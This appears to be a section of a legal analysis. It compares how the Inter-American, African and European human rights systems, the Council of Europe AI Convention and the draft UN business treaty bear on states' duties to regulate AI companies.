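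The handbook binds neither states nor the Court. The Council of Europe's introductory page, *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*, describes it as a tool for officials and does not claim to predict the outcome of future cases. Governments have treated it the same way. When the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for a formal recommendation on AI in migration, they pointed to the handbook as a "practical resource" in the Committee of Ministers' reply, *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2026).

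A claimant could still use it as evidence that member governments knew about the risks of biased and opaque AI systems. But a government could cite the weaker 2016 wording to deny that it had to make corporate human rights due diligence compulsory.

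## What the Inter-American and African systems require

In 2021, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights began moving towards holding that states must make corporate human rights due diligence compulsory, and by 2025 it had adopted that position for climate change. The European Court of Human Rights has never done so. The Inter-American Court also gives more weight to precaution than the European Court and orders more detailed remedies. In Africa, the main cases concern oil production in Nigeria and toxic waste that reached Côte d'Ivoire on a ship hired by a multinational. None of these cases involved AI, but most concerned a state's failure to control private businesses, which is also the usual problem with commercial AI.

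### The Miskito divers

Indigenous Miskito men dive for lobster off Honduras for fishing companies. Deep dives have left many of them with decompression sickness, the illness that harmed the North Sea divers in *Vilnes*. In *Miskito Divers v. Honduras* (2021), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on the cases of 42 victims. Thirty-four had diving accidents, and 12 of them died. Seven others died when a gas tank exploded on their boat. The last victim, a 16-year-old boy, is still missing after a boat owner abandoned him in a canoe as a punishment.

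Honduras adopted safety rules for underwater fishing in 2001, and the Court considered them adequate. But officials did not inspect the boats or enforce the rules. Only 18 of the divers or their families received any compensation, and only two received the full amount. The Court held that Honduras had violated the rights to life and personal integrity, among others.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also drew on the Guiding Principles to set out what states must require of companies. The Principles let states choose whether to make corporate human rights due diligence compulsory, but the Court said that states must have regulations requiring companies to act to respect human rights. States should also ensure that companies have human rights policies, carry out due diligence and remedy the harm they cause. Companies need not guarantee results, but they must keep assessing the risks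 and respond in proportion to them. States can usually decide how to meet a due diligence obligation, but here the Court specified some of the means.

The Court repeated this part of the judgment two years later in *La Oroya*, a case that Peru contested. This helps answer an objection a government could raise, that the passage was unnecessary in the Honduran case. Honduras had already accepted responsibility in a settlement, both sides had asked the Court to develop the law, nobody argued for a narrower duty, and the breach rested on the missing inspections.

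For AI, the closest parallel is preparing training data. A contractor in Colombia might pay people to sort violent images all day so that a foreign developer can train a content filter. Colombia could not rely on a good labour code if nobody inspected the contractor. The Court added that states must take measures to hold transnational companies accountable when they benefit from the work of national companies in their production chains. Those companies would include the developer that buys the labelled images.

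### Rights to work and health

The Inter-American Court also rules directly on rights that the European Convention does not contain. It derives rights to safe working conditions, health, social security and a healthy environment from article 26 of the American Convention. If warehouse software set a pace of work that injured employees, the injured workers could complain that the state had failed to protect their right to safe working conditions. In Europe, they would probably have to show that the injuries seriously affected their private life or put their lives at risk.

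The majority of the Court has used article 26 this way since *Lagos del Campo v. Peru* (2017). Some judges, including Humberto Sierra Porto and Eduardo Vio Grossi, have objected. The article commits states to achieve these rights progressively, and the objectors do not think it lets individuals sue over them.

The right to health was central in *Vera Rojas v. Chile*. Martina Vera Rojas has Leigh syndrome, a progressive disease that damages the nerves and muscles. According to ESCR-Net's *Vera Rojas and others vs Chile* (2022), her parents had bought private insurance with special cover for catastrophic illness and treatment at home. In 2010 the insurer, Isapre MasVida, withdrew the home treatment. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2021) held Chile responsible for violating her rights to health and social security, among others, and also her right to life, even though she was still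 alive.

Honduras had adequate rules but did not enforce them, whereas Chile's regulations allowed insurers to exclude chronic illness from home care. A state could repeat Chile's failure with AI if its law let an insurer end a patient's cover because a model predicted that she would not recover, without any doctor reviewing the decision. The state could not defend itself by showing that the insurer had obeyed the law, because the law itself would be at fault.

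### La Oroya and the moving deadlines

La Oroya, a town of about 33,000 people in the Peruvian Andes, has a large smelter that opened in 1922 and produced 99% of the town's air pollutants. In 1999 health officials found 17.5 times as much lead in the air as the United States standard allowed. Lead levels in residents' blood were more than three times the World Health Organization's limit.

As the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recounted, Peru approved a ten-year clean-up plan in January 1997 and sold the smelter that year to Doe Run Peru, an affiliate of an American company. The plan included plants to turn the smelter's sulphurous gases into acid. In 2005 Doe Run asked for more time, blaming a poor metals market, and the ministry extended the deadline to October 2009. A few months before that date, the company ran short of money and stopped work. Its employees went on strike for 93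 days, and some pressed the authorities to relax the plan. Peru then passed a law allowing more time. When the plan expired in 2010, the company had not finished the acid plants.

The Court found Peru responsible for violating several rights, including the right to a healthy environment. Verfassungsblog's *La Oroya and Inter-American Innovations on the Right to a Healthy Environment* (2024) notes that this was the Court's first judgment to set standards for that right in a case that did not involve Indigenous peoples.

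An AI regulator could easily repeat Peru's mistake. It might give developers a year to fix a known fault in medical chatbots, then extend the deadline whenever they complained about the cost. Patients would remain exposed to a danger the state had already recognised, even if each extension looked reasonable at the time, particularly if jobs depended on it. The state's own deadlines would be evidence against it.

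The judges also said that more hazardous activities require a higher standard of diligence. They held that states must act on "plausible indications" that an activity could cause serious and irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty. They then restated this precautionary duty more broadly, saying that to protect life and personal integrity, states must take effective measures against "serious or irreversible harm" without waiting for certainty.

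A claimant in an AI case would rely on the broader wording, because it does not mention the environment. The government could answer that the whole passage is about the environment, and that nobody doubted lead is poisonous. The judgment gives her stronger support than *Tătar* did, since the Inter-American Court expressly linked precaution to the right to life. But it does not settle whether precaution applies to a danger whose existence experts dispute.

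### Enhanced due diligence

In 2023 Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what human rights law requires of states on climate change. The Court answered in Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 that states must act with "enhanced" due diligence, which is stricter than the ordinary standard (official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, 2025).

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights started from the rule that due diligence varies with the risk, the urgency and the available scientific and technological information. It found that climate change calls for more than usual because so much is known about it, the effects are extremely grave, and states must act soon to avoid irreparable harm. Enhanced due diligence requires a state, among other things, to:

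- assess the risks thoroughly and in depth
- take ambitious preventive measures before the worst happens
- use the best available science
- consider human rights in every climate policy, so that it does not make anyone more vulnerable
- monitor the effects of its measures permanently
- comply strictly with people's rights to information, participation and justice
- account openly for what it does
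- regulate and supervise corporate due diligence
- cooperate more closely with other states, especially on technology, finance and expertise.

The Court went further on companies than it had in *Miskito Divers*, where it said only that states "should" ensure that companies carry out due diligence. States must now pass laws requiring companies to exercise due diligence on human rights and climate change throughout the value chain, from suppliers to customers. States must also make companies disclose emissions and must discourage undue corporate influence on climate regulation.

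### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

The Court's reasoning is easier to apply to AI than its conclusion about climate change. The Court derived the enhanced standard from the general duty to prevent violations, and its reasoning does not limit that standard to climate change. *Enhanced Due Diligence* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that how much a state must do depends on the risk, the vulnerability of the people affected and the state of scientific knowledge. In *La Oroya*, the Court had already called for more diligence over hazardous industries. A claimant would therefore have to show that a particular AI risk is comparably grave, urgent and well understood.

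Few AI risks clearly meet all of those conditions. Researchers have thoroughly documented discrimination by welfare software, but a government can often reverse the damage by restoring a benefit and paying arrears. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause irreversible harm, and the speed of AI development makes the risk urgent, but there is much less evidence about how likely this is. The Court relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose methods governments widely accept, when it called climate harm largely predictable. The UN established a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it has no comparable record.

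A court could apply the list in stages. It could first require a government to assess the biological risk in depth, which is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, and leave stricter measures until the results are in. In its account of good science, the Court said that states should consider whether findings are peer-reviewed, disclose their uncertainties, and can be reproduced from published data. A developer's unpublished safety tests would do badly on these criteria, so a government that relied on them alone would have a weak case.

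One passage might support Druzin and colleagues' argument about human extinction. The Court reasoned that human rights would mean little on an uninhabitable planet, and concluded that international law prohibits, without exception, massive and irreversible damage to the environment. The same logic could apply to any technology capable of ending human life. But the judges tied the prohibition to the balance of ecosystems and based it on climate science, so extending it to a disputed danger from software would be a large step.

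Advisory opinions can influence national courts in Latin America even though they are not judgments against any state. Under the doctrine of control of conventionality, the Inter-American Court expects every authority in a state party, including its judges, to apply national law consistently with the state's human rights obligations. A Brazilian judge deciding whether a regulator had neglected an AI product could draw on OC-32/25 without waiting for a case to reach the Court.

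### Oil production in Ogoniland

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects health and a satisfactory environment, so African judges do not have to derive these rights from other provisions. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied both rights in *SERAC v. Nigeria* (2001). Two campaign groups, one Nigerian and one based in New York, had complained about oil production in Ogoniland in the Niger Delta. Nigeria's state oil company was the majority partner in a consortium with a Shell subsidiary. The groups said the consortium had polluted the land and water, and that soldiers had attacked villages whose residents protested.

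The Commission found that Nigeria had violated the Charter. It cited *Velásquez Rodríguez* and held that governments must protect people from "damaging acts that may be perpetrated by private parties", words that the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights later quoted. The Commission said that a government should require and publish environmental and social impact studies before any major industrial development, at least permit independent monitoring, and inform the communities exposed to the danger and let them be heard. The Commission recommended compensation and a clean-up, but it could not order either.

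These requirements would apply almost unchanged to a large AI data centre, such as one that draws heavily on a dry region's water. They are harder to apply to a hiring tool because there is no local community to consult, but a government could still require the developer to publish an assessment of the tool's effects on job applicants. *SERAC* is a weaker precedent for a state that only fails to supervise a company, because Nigeria was a partner in the business and its soldiers committed some of the abuses.

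### Toxic waste in Abidjan

In August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship hired by the trading company Trafigura, unloaded toxic waste in Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire. A local company, Tommy, had agreed to treat it, but the waste ended up at sites around the city. At least 17 people died, and the government counted about 100,000 victims. Three human rights organisations took the state to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2016. The court ruled on the case in *Ivorian League for Human Rights (LIDHO) and Others* (2023).

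The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that the authorities knew the ship carried industrial chemical waste and let it unload. It also found that they had not checked whether Tommy had the skills and equipment for the job, and had not done enough to limit the harm after the dumping. The Court held that Côte d'Ivoire had violated the right to life of everyone exposed to the waste, not just of those who died. Citing the Guiding Principles, it said that companies are also responsible, including for carrying out due diligence, but it placed the main responsibility on the state.

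Much of the judgment concerns the aftermath. In a February 2007 agreement, Trafigura promised to pay 95 billion CFA francs (about $200 million at the time), and the government promised those involved immunity from prosecution. Ivorian courts awarded compensation to at most seven of the more than 16,000 victims who sued, and rejected the other claims for lack of proof that the waste had caused the illnesses. The African Court held that, in a disaster of this size, the national courts should have widened their investigations to cover all the victims. It found that the state had violated the right to an effective remedy.

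That part of the ruling could help people harmed by AI. If a faulty diagnostic system misread scans at dozens of hospitals, few patients could prove that the software caused their injury. Under the African Court's reasoning, the state could not leave each of them to find the evidence alone. A ministry settling with the developer would also have to avoid signing away the patients' right to sue. FIDH, one of the organisations that brought the case, published a statement, *Ivory Coast*, in which its president, Alice Mogwe, hoped that the judgment would discourage such agreements.

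The Court also found a violation of the right to information. The government had opened telephone lines and announced which sites people should avoid, but it had not explained exactly what the waste contained or how it might affect them in the long term. After the diagnostic failure, the equivalent would be to publish which hospitals had used the system, what errors it made and which patients needed new scans.

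The judges ordered Côte d'Ivoire to set up a compensation fund in consultation with the victims. The state must pay in the money it received from Trafigura and add its own if that is not enough.

Mpunga-Biayi (2025), in *The responsibility of states for environmental damage caused by multinational corporations*, takes the judgment to mean that states must act to prevent such damage, with clear laws and institutions. Tchikaya (2023), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya*, considered the state's liability poorly established and attributed damage to Trafigura.

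The precedent has limits when applied to AI. Côte d'Ivoire offered no defence on the alleged violations, so the Court heard only one side. The Court also relied heavily on the Bamako Convention, an African treaty that forbids importing hazardous waste, but no treaty forbids African states from importing dangerous AI models.

### The African Commission's resolution on AI

The African Commission addressed AI directly in Resolution 473, adopted in February 2021. It called on states to ensure that the development and use of AI, robotics and other new technologies comply with the African Charter, and to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework. It also called on them to ensure that technologies imported from other continents suit African conditions or are adapted to them, and that people keep meaningful control over AI.

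The Commission also committed to a study that would lead to more detailed guidelines and norms. In March 2025 it decided to prepare separate guidelines to help states monitor how technology companies protect the integrity of information.

A health ministry might import a skin-cancer detector that its developer had tested almost entirely on light-skinned patients. Under Resolution 473, the ministry should have the system tested on local patients, and adapted if necessary, before hospitals use it. The resolution does not bind states, but the right to health in the Charter does. A claimant could cite the resolution to show that the government had known about this kind of risk since 2021.

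### The three systems compared

| | European Court | Inter-American Court | African Commission and Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must states require corporate human rights due diligence? | Not so far | They should ensure that companies carry it out, and must require it by law for climate change | The Court treats it as a responsibility of companies and has not clearly told states to require it |
| Precaution | Applied to pollution, including under the right to life | Part of the duty to protect life and personal integrity, in environmental cases | Less developed, though states must require impact studies and act on foreseeable threats |
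| Reparations | Mostly money, sometimes with general measures | Money, clean-up, health care, prosecutions and better regulation | The Commission recommends; the Court has ordered a compensation fund |
| Who may bring a case? | Victims, and some associations in climate cases | Any person, group or recognised organisation may petition the Commission, but only the Commission or a state can take a case to the Court | Anyone may complain to the Commission; individuals and organisations can go to the Court only if the state allows it |

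The Inter-American Court requires the most of states, especially in its orders. In *Miskito Divers* it endorsed a settlement that included medical care, housing, scholarships, a television documentary and better oversight of industrial fishing. PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Rules Peru Violated Right to a Healthy* (2024) reports that each victim in La Oroya was to receive between $30,000 and $65,000, with more for women, children and older people. Peru also had to restore the damaged ecosystems, strictly enforce its environmental standards and prosecute those responsible. In an AI case, similar orders might require a state to audit every hospital that used a faulty system and find the patients the system had harmed.

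Such orders are harder to carry out than a payment. AIDA, an environmental law organisation, found minimal progress in La Oroya two years after the Court's ruling, which it blamed on a lack of political will.

The standing rules in both the Inter-American and African systems would let a digital rights group bring a complaint about a biased lending system without being a victim itself, although in the Inter-American system it would normally have to identify the people harmed. In *LIDHO*, the African Court accepted the three organisations because the case was in the public interest. Inter-American proceedings are slow, however. The Miskito associations petitioned the Commission in November 2004, and the Court received the case in 2019 and gave judgment in August 2021, a period in which developers would have replaced an AI model many times.

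A state can get an answer sooner by requesting an advisory opinion, as Chile and Colombia did. Any member of the Organization of American States (OAS) may ask the Inter-American Court about its human rights obligations, and the African Court can advise African Union members and bodies. Afronomicslaw (2025) notes that the African Court has also received a request about climate change. A request about AI would let judges define the duty before a disaster leads to a case.

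Neither court has jurisdiction over the countries that lead in AI. The United States signed the American Convention but never ratified it, and Canada has not joined it. The Inter-American Commission can still examine complaints against both under the American Declaration, but it can only make recommendations. Both countries are OAS members, and in OC-32/25 the Inter-American Court said all OAS members should take its interpretation into account. China, India, Japan and South Korea belong to none of the three regional systems. The European Court covers the United Kingdom, France and Germany, but Russia left the European Convention in 2022.

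Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have joined the African Court but have not allowed individuals and organisations to sue them there. Côte d'Ivoire allowed such suits when the waste case began but withdrew its consent in 2020, so victims of a new disaster in Abidjan could not bring a similar case to the Court. They could still complain to the African Commission.

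## What the AI Convention and the draft business treaty add

The regional courts have had to work out states' duties from treaties that do not mention AI. The Council of Europe adopted its AI Convention in May 2024, but it is not yet in force. It obliges states to address the risks that private companies create with AI but leaves them largely free to choose how. Governments are separately negotiating a UN treaty on business and human rights that would require states to make corporate human rights due diligence compulsory. The treaty would cover AI companies along with all others, but governments have not agreed on a text after twelve rounds of talks.

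### Public authorities and their contractors

Under Article 3(1)(a), the whole AI Convention applies to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, at every stage of a system's life from design to retirement.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, matches this rule to articles 5 and 8 on state responsibility, which attribute some private conduct to the state. But the treaty may cover more companies than article 5, which applies only if national law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report, Article 3(1)(a) includes companies that work under a contract with a public authority. If a city hires a company to run its homeless shelters and the company's software allocates the beds, it is doubtful that the company is exercising governmental authority,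 but the contract would probably be enough to bring it under the AI Convention.

Stoyanova accepts that the different wording creates some ambiguity, but she considers it clear that an authority delegating a task remains responsible for the AI its contractor uses.

### The choice over private companies

Most commercial AI falls under Article 3(1)(b), which covers all other private actors. Each party must "address risks and impacts" arising from these actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. That purpose is to keep such activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

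When it signs or ratifies the treaty, the party must declare how it will do this. It can either apply the treaty's principles and main obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

The duty to address the risks is therefore binding, but a party has great freedom in how it does so. Under the Explanatory Report, new legislation may be unnecessary, and parties may use administrative or even voluntary measures. For this reason, Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two options.

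The choice could still matter a great deal to someone harmed by a company. Suppose a recruitment firm's software rejects a woman's job application. If her country applies the chapters to companies, it must ensure that she can get enough information to contest the decision, provided the software can significantly affect human rights. If it has chosen other measures instead, it might rely on existing discrimination law and a voluntary code for recruiters. If a ministry used the same software to fill a civil service post, the chapters would apply whichever option her country had chosen.

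### How the drafters reached this compromise

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up an expert committee to study whether the Council of Europe needed a treaty on AI. The experts' December 2020 report included the option of a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion. The experts saw advantages in this approach because detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid regulation could obstruct innovation.

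A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the text. The United States and other non-members took part because the Council of Europe wanted a treaty that states elsewhere could join. The early drafts would have regulated companies directly and given individuals specific rights. Stoyanova found that the negotiators removed most of these provisions in the July 2023 draft and never restored them.

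| Subject | Drafts of 2022 and early 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The treaty applies whether a public or a private actor carries out the activity | Each party chooses how to address risks from private actors |
| Records | A right of access to the relevant records | States must ensure that companies or authorities document relevant information and, where appropriate, give it to affected people |
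| Human review | A right to have a human review a decision | No specific right, only a general duty to provide effective procedural safeguards |
| Talking to a machine | A right to know that one is interacting with AI | States must "seek to ensure" that people are told, as appropriate for the context |

Outsiders cannot establish which governments demanded these changes. The committee settled the most contentious issues in closed meetings, and in 2023 its chair, Thomas Schneider, called leaks of delegations' positions unacceptable. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in April 2025, the secretariat told her they were not public. Critics have blamed US involvement for weaker safeguards and for the exclusion of campaign groups from the drafting. Stoyanova reports this criticism but considers any single country's influence difficult to document.

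The secrecy also makes the treaty harder to interpret. Lawyers often consult the negotiating record when a treaty's wording is ambiguous, and they would want to do so for the phrase "other appropriate measures".

### What the EU and Ukraine declared

By October 2026, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had made declarations under Article 3(1)(b), according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.

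The EU made the same choice but specified that it will apply the chapters through its AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. Other EU laws may contribute. The EU's declaration is more useful to a claimant than Norway's because it identifies the rules that companies must follow. It is also narrower, since it does not mention companies that make a system in the EU and sell it only abroad.

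The declaration could restrain the EU if it later weakened the AI Act. The EU would still have promised to apply the treaty's chapters to companies, and other parties could ask whether the remaining rules were sufficient. The EU could avoid this by amending its declaration, but it would have to do so publicly.

Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures consistent with the treaty's object and purpose, but it did not name any. A Ukrainian claimant therefore could not use the declaration to show that the state had promised her anything specific, and would have to look to Ukraine's ordinary law to find out what protection she had. This may be temporary, because Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act if it joined.

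The other signatories, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, must make their choice by the time they ratify.

### Remedies and information

Article 14 of the AI Convention requires parties to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI activities, but only to the extent that their other international obligations already require a remedy, and in a manner consistent with their own legal systems. Joining the treaty therefore probably does not oblige a state to provide any remedy it did not already owe.

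Article 14 of the AI Convention mostly adds duties about evidence. For AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is recorded and available to the authorities entitled to see it. Affected people should also receive it where appropriate. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority.

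Suppose a bank refuses a man a mortgage after a model scores his application. If the treaty's chapters apply to banks, the bank would have to tell him more than that "an automated assessment" was unfavourable. He would at least need to know which facts counted against him, so that he could correct a mistake or show that the model had used his postcode as a proxy for his ethnicity.

Article 15 of the AI Convention requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's enjoyment of human rights. It also contains the weakened rule on telling people they are dealing with a machine. That rule would matter most for a service such as online counselling, where a user might confide in a chatbot because she believed it was a person.

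### Risk management and possible bans

Under Article 16 of the AI Convention, parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must account for the severity and probability of harm, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system is first used and after a significant modification. A government could not satisfy this duty with a single approval if the developer later replaced the underlying model.

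Unlike the EU's AI Act, the AI Convention doesn't sort AI systems into risk categories. Stoyanova attributes this to the Convention's more abstract character and argues that it doesn't weaken the obligations. She is right that a general duty can be as binding as a detailed one, but a breach of it is harder to prove. If the law lists systems, claimants can point out that the government failed to regulate one of them, whereas under Article 16 they would have to show that the government's measures were inadequate for the particular risk.

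Parties must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government makes that judgement itself. A government might breach this duty if it never considered whether schools should use software to read pupils' emotions, but probably would not if it examined the evidence and decided against a ban.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a method for carrying out such assessments in November 2024. It is called HUDERIA, after the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment at its centre. It has four parts, which an insurer could apply as follows to a model that flags suspicious claims:

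- **Context-based risk analysis.** The insurer considers what the model is for, how its developer built it and where staff will use it. If the model could hardly affect anyone's rights, the insurer can stop here.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** It consults people whom the model might affect, such as claimants with disabilities whose medical bills look unusual.
- **Risk and impact assessment.** It estimates how serious the harm would be, how many people might suffer it, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
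- **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to avoid or reduce the harm, for instance by having an employee check every flagged claim, and how to put things right for people it has wrongly accused.

The insurer would repeat the process when the model or its use changed. The process resembles corporate human rights due diligence but examines one AI system at a time rather than a company's whole business.

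HUDERIA is not legally binding, and parties can use another method to comply with Article 16. It might still help a claimant show what a careful government would have required. The method depends heavily on the honesty of whoever applies it, because a company that wants to release a product quickly has a reason to rate the risks as low. A state that relied on such assessments would have to check at least some of them.

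### Security, defence and research

The AI Convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights was concerned that these exemptions weaken accountability in high-risk settings.

The national security exemption also benefits companies that sell to security agencies. If a developer adapted a model to help an intelligence service select people for surveillance, the government could exclude that work from the AI Convention, but the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply because it protects privacy even in national security cases. The AI Convention would still cover the developer's sales to ordinary businesses.

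The exclusion for research is more important for the companies that build the most capable models. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a model in a laboratory would usually be exempt, but testing an unreleased medical chatbot on real patients would not. A test in which a model could get into other people's computer systems would probably not be exempt either.

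The treaty therefore offers little protection against dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model from a developer with poor security. A claimant would have to rely on the general duty to protect life, which has no exception for research.

### Supervision without a court

The AI Convention has no court, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it. A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states and the EU, will supervise it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Its reports must cover what it has done about private companies as well as public authorities.

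The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes. It cannot order a government to change its law or compensate anyone. Its members may also be reluctant to criticise, because they will be judging policies much like their own. Public reports could still help campaigners, since a government such as Ukraine's would have to reveal what its "other appropriate measures" were.

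Each party to the AI Convention must set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with adequate powers, expertise and money. For most people, this body would be the only place to take a complaint about the treaty itself. The European Court of Human Rights could not find a state in breach of the AI Convention, because it rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols.

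### Why the treaty is not yet in force

To enter into force, the AI Convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

Albania became the 21st signatory to the AI Convention on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only one ratification, by the EU. Nobody had ratified the convention by the end of 2025, so the websites that say it entered into force that year are wrong.

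Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council of Europe, including Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. None of the EU's member states has signed separately, so the three required ratifications will probably have to come from these fifteen. The treaty would then take effect on the first day of the month after three full months had passed, so if the fifth ratification came in January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

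Under a general rule of treaty law, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, but does not have to carry it out. The United States signed the AI Convention in September 2024 and has not ratified it. China has not signed.

### A gap in protection or a guide for judges?

The UN Working Group criticised the AI Convention because each signatory decides how far, "if at all", its measures will apply to private companies that do not work for the state. The group believes this creates a gap in the protection of rights.

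The criticism is fair of the detailed measures, but Article 3(1)(b) still requires every party to address the risks from companies and forbids it to use the choice to limit its existing human rights obligations. Ukraine would still be bound by the European Convention, which already requires it to supervise dangerous private activities (*Fadeyeva*, *Öneryıldız*). The gap is likely to matter more in countries such as Canada and Japan, where no regional human rights court can make up for weak measures.

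Stoyanova is more hopeful. She argues that Article 3(1)(b) of the AI Convention imposes positive obligations to regulate companies, much as the European Convention does. She also argues that the treaty's principles, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and reliability, could guide the interpretation of existing human rights law. The European Court regularly consults other treaties, including those of the Council of Europe, when it interprets the European Convention.

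Past judgments of the European Court of Human Rights give some support to an applicant who relies on the AI Convention. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the Court held that it could take account of treaties the respondent state had not ratified if they reflected common ground among modern societies. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), about a child born outside marriage, it relied on two treaties, each ratified by only four states. But the Court noted that both of those treaties were in force, and the AI Convention is not.

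A government that had chosen "other appropriate measures" could also object that it had lawfully declined to apply the treaty's chapters to companies, so the Court should not impose them through the European Convention. The claimant could reply that she was relying on the European Convention and using the newer treaty only to interpret it. Her reply would be convincing for transparency or non-discrimination, which the Court already protects in other contexts. It would be less convincing for a specific measure such as testing before release, because the drafters deliberately left states free to choose.

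The principles are also rather abstract. A judge cannot tell from the word "reliability" how often a medical chatbot may give the wrong dose before the state must intervene. The principles will probably be most useful for identifying the issues a government should have considered, as *Bărbulescu* did for monitoring at work.

### What the UN business treaty would require

The draft business treaty covers what states must demand of private companies, a question the AI Convention leaves to each party. The UN Human Rights Council started the negotiations in June 2014, when it adopted a resolution from Ecuador and South Africa by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China and India voted in favour, while the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan voted against.

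The treaty would bind states, which would then have to impose duties on companies through national law. *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, by the Lisbon research centre NOVA BHRE, describes the aim as making human rights protection in global value chains a legal requirement as well as a moral expectation.

The latest complete draft dates from July 2023. It covers all businesses, though states could adjust the requirements to a company's size and the severity of the risk. Its definition of business activities includes those carried out by electronic means, so a company that offered a chatbot only online would fall within it. The main provisions would require states to:

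- regulate companies effectively and make human rights due diligence legally enforceable (Article 6)
- give victims access to an effective remedy and reduce the obstacles they face in court (Article 7)
- make companies legally liable for human rights abuses (Article 8).

An AI developer's due diligence would have to cover its suppliers as well as its products. It would include the working conditions of the contractors who label its training data and the effects of its model on job applicants or patients.

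An earlier draft of the business treaty, from 2021, would have required states to let judges reverse the burden of proof in appropriate cases. This rule would be especially useful for AI, and Lyra Jakulevičienė later urged the same change for AI providers.

The draft business treaty would strengthen the duty to protect mainly by making clear that states that ratify it must require companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Whether states already have that obligation is disputed.

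The draft business treaty would settle less about AI itself. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and the 2023 draft has no rules on testing models or on dividing responsibility between developer and deployer. Governments would have to set these rules in their own laws, perhaps with the help of the AI Convention.

### Negotiations in late 2026

The chair, Ecuador's Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, has proposed new wording for some articles since 2023, and states have been discussing the text article by article. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) counted 63 participating states in October 2025. ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* reports that at that session they negotiated Articles 12 to 24 and discussed the chair's changes to Articles 4 to 11. Only 35 states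 attended a preparatory meeting in May 2026, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* reports that divisions over the text continued there.

The twelfth session took place in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. Rusca's *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales* (2026) reported that the states unanimously approved a plan for a new draft, three more consultations and another round of negotiations in October 2027. South Centre's *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* had said in March 2026 that the process was in its "final, politically decisive phase", a description that now looks premature.

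Some campaigners want the treaty to create an international tribunal for multinational companies. They argue that companies can already use international mechanisms to protect their investments, while the people they harm must rely on national courts that may lack jurisdiction, money or the will to act. Rusca says Cuba and Palestine supported the idea in October, and the campaigners reported interest from other delegations. *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* (Huruy, 2026) also describes the proposal as gaining ground in Geneva.

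Such a tribunal could hold an AI company responsible under international law, which no human rights court can do now. It would go much further than the 2023 draft, which leaves liability to national law, and governments have not agreed to create one. Insisting on a tribunal could also discourage states that already have doubts about the treaty.

CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations, asked governments to prioritise substance over speed. It wanted better access to remedies and clearer corporate accountability across whole value chains, and considered participation by the EU and its member states crucial. Some member states have shown little interest. In the APA-OTS press release *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), two Austrian campaign groups complained that their government had not spoken once in eleven years of negotiations.

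### The Munich proposal

Neither text is a worldwide treaty written specifically for AI. The UN Working Group noted in 2025 that some experts have called for one. Scholars have proposed one, the draft Munich convention on AI and human rights, but governments are not negotiating it, so it creates no duties for states. A 2025 white paper edited by Alexander Kriebitz and Caitlin Corrigan also called for a comprehensive framework under international law.

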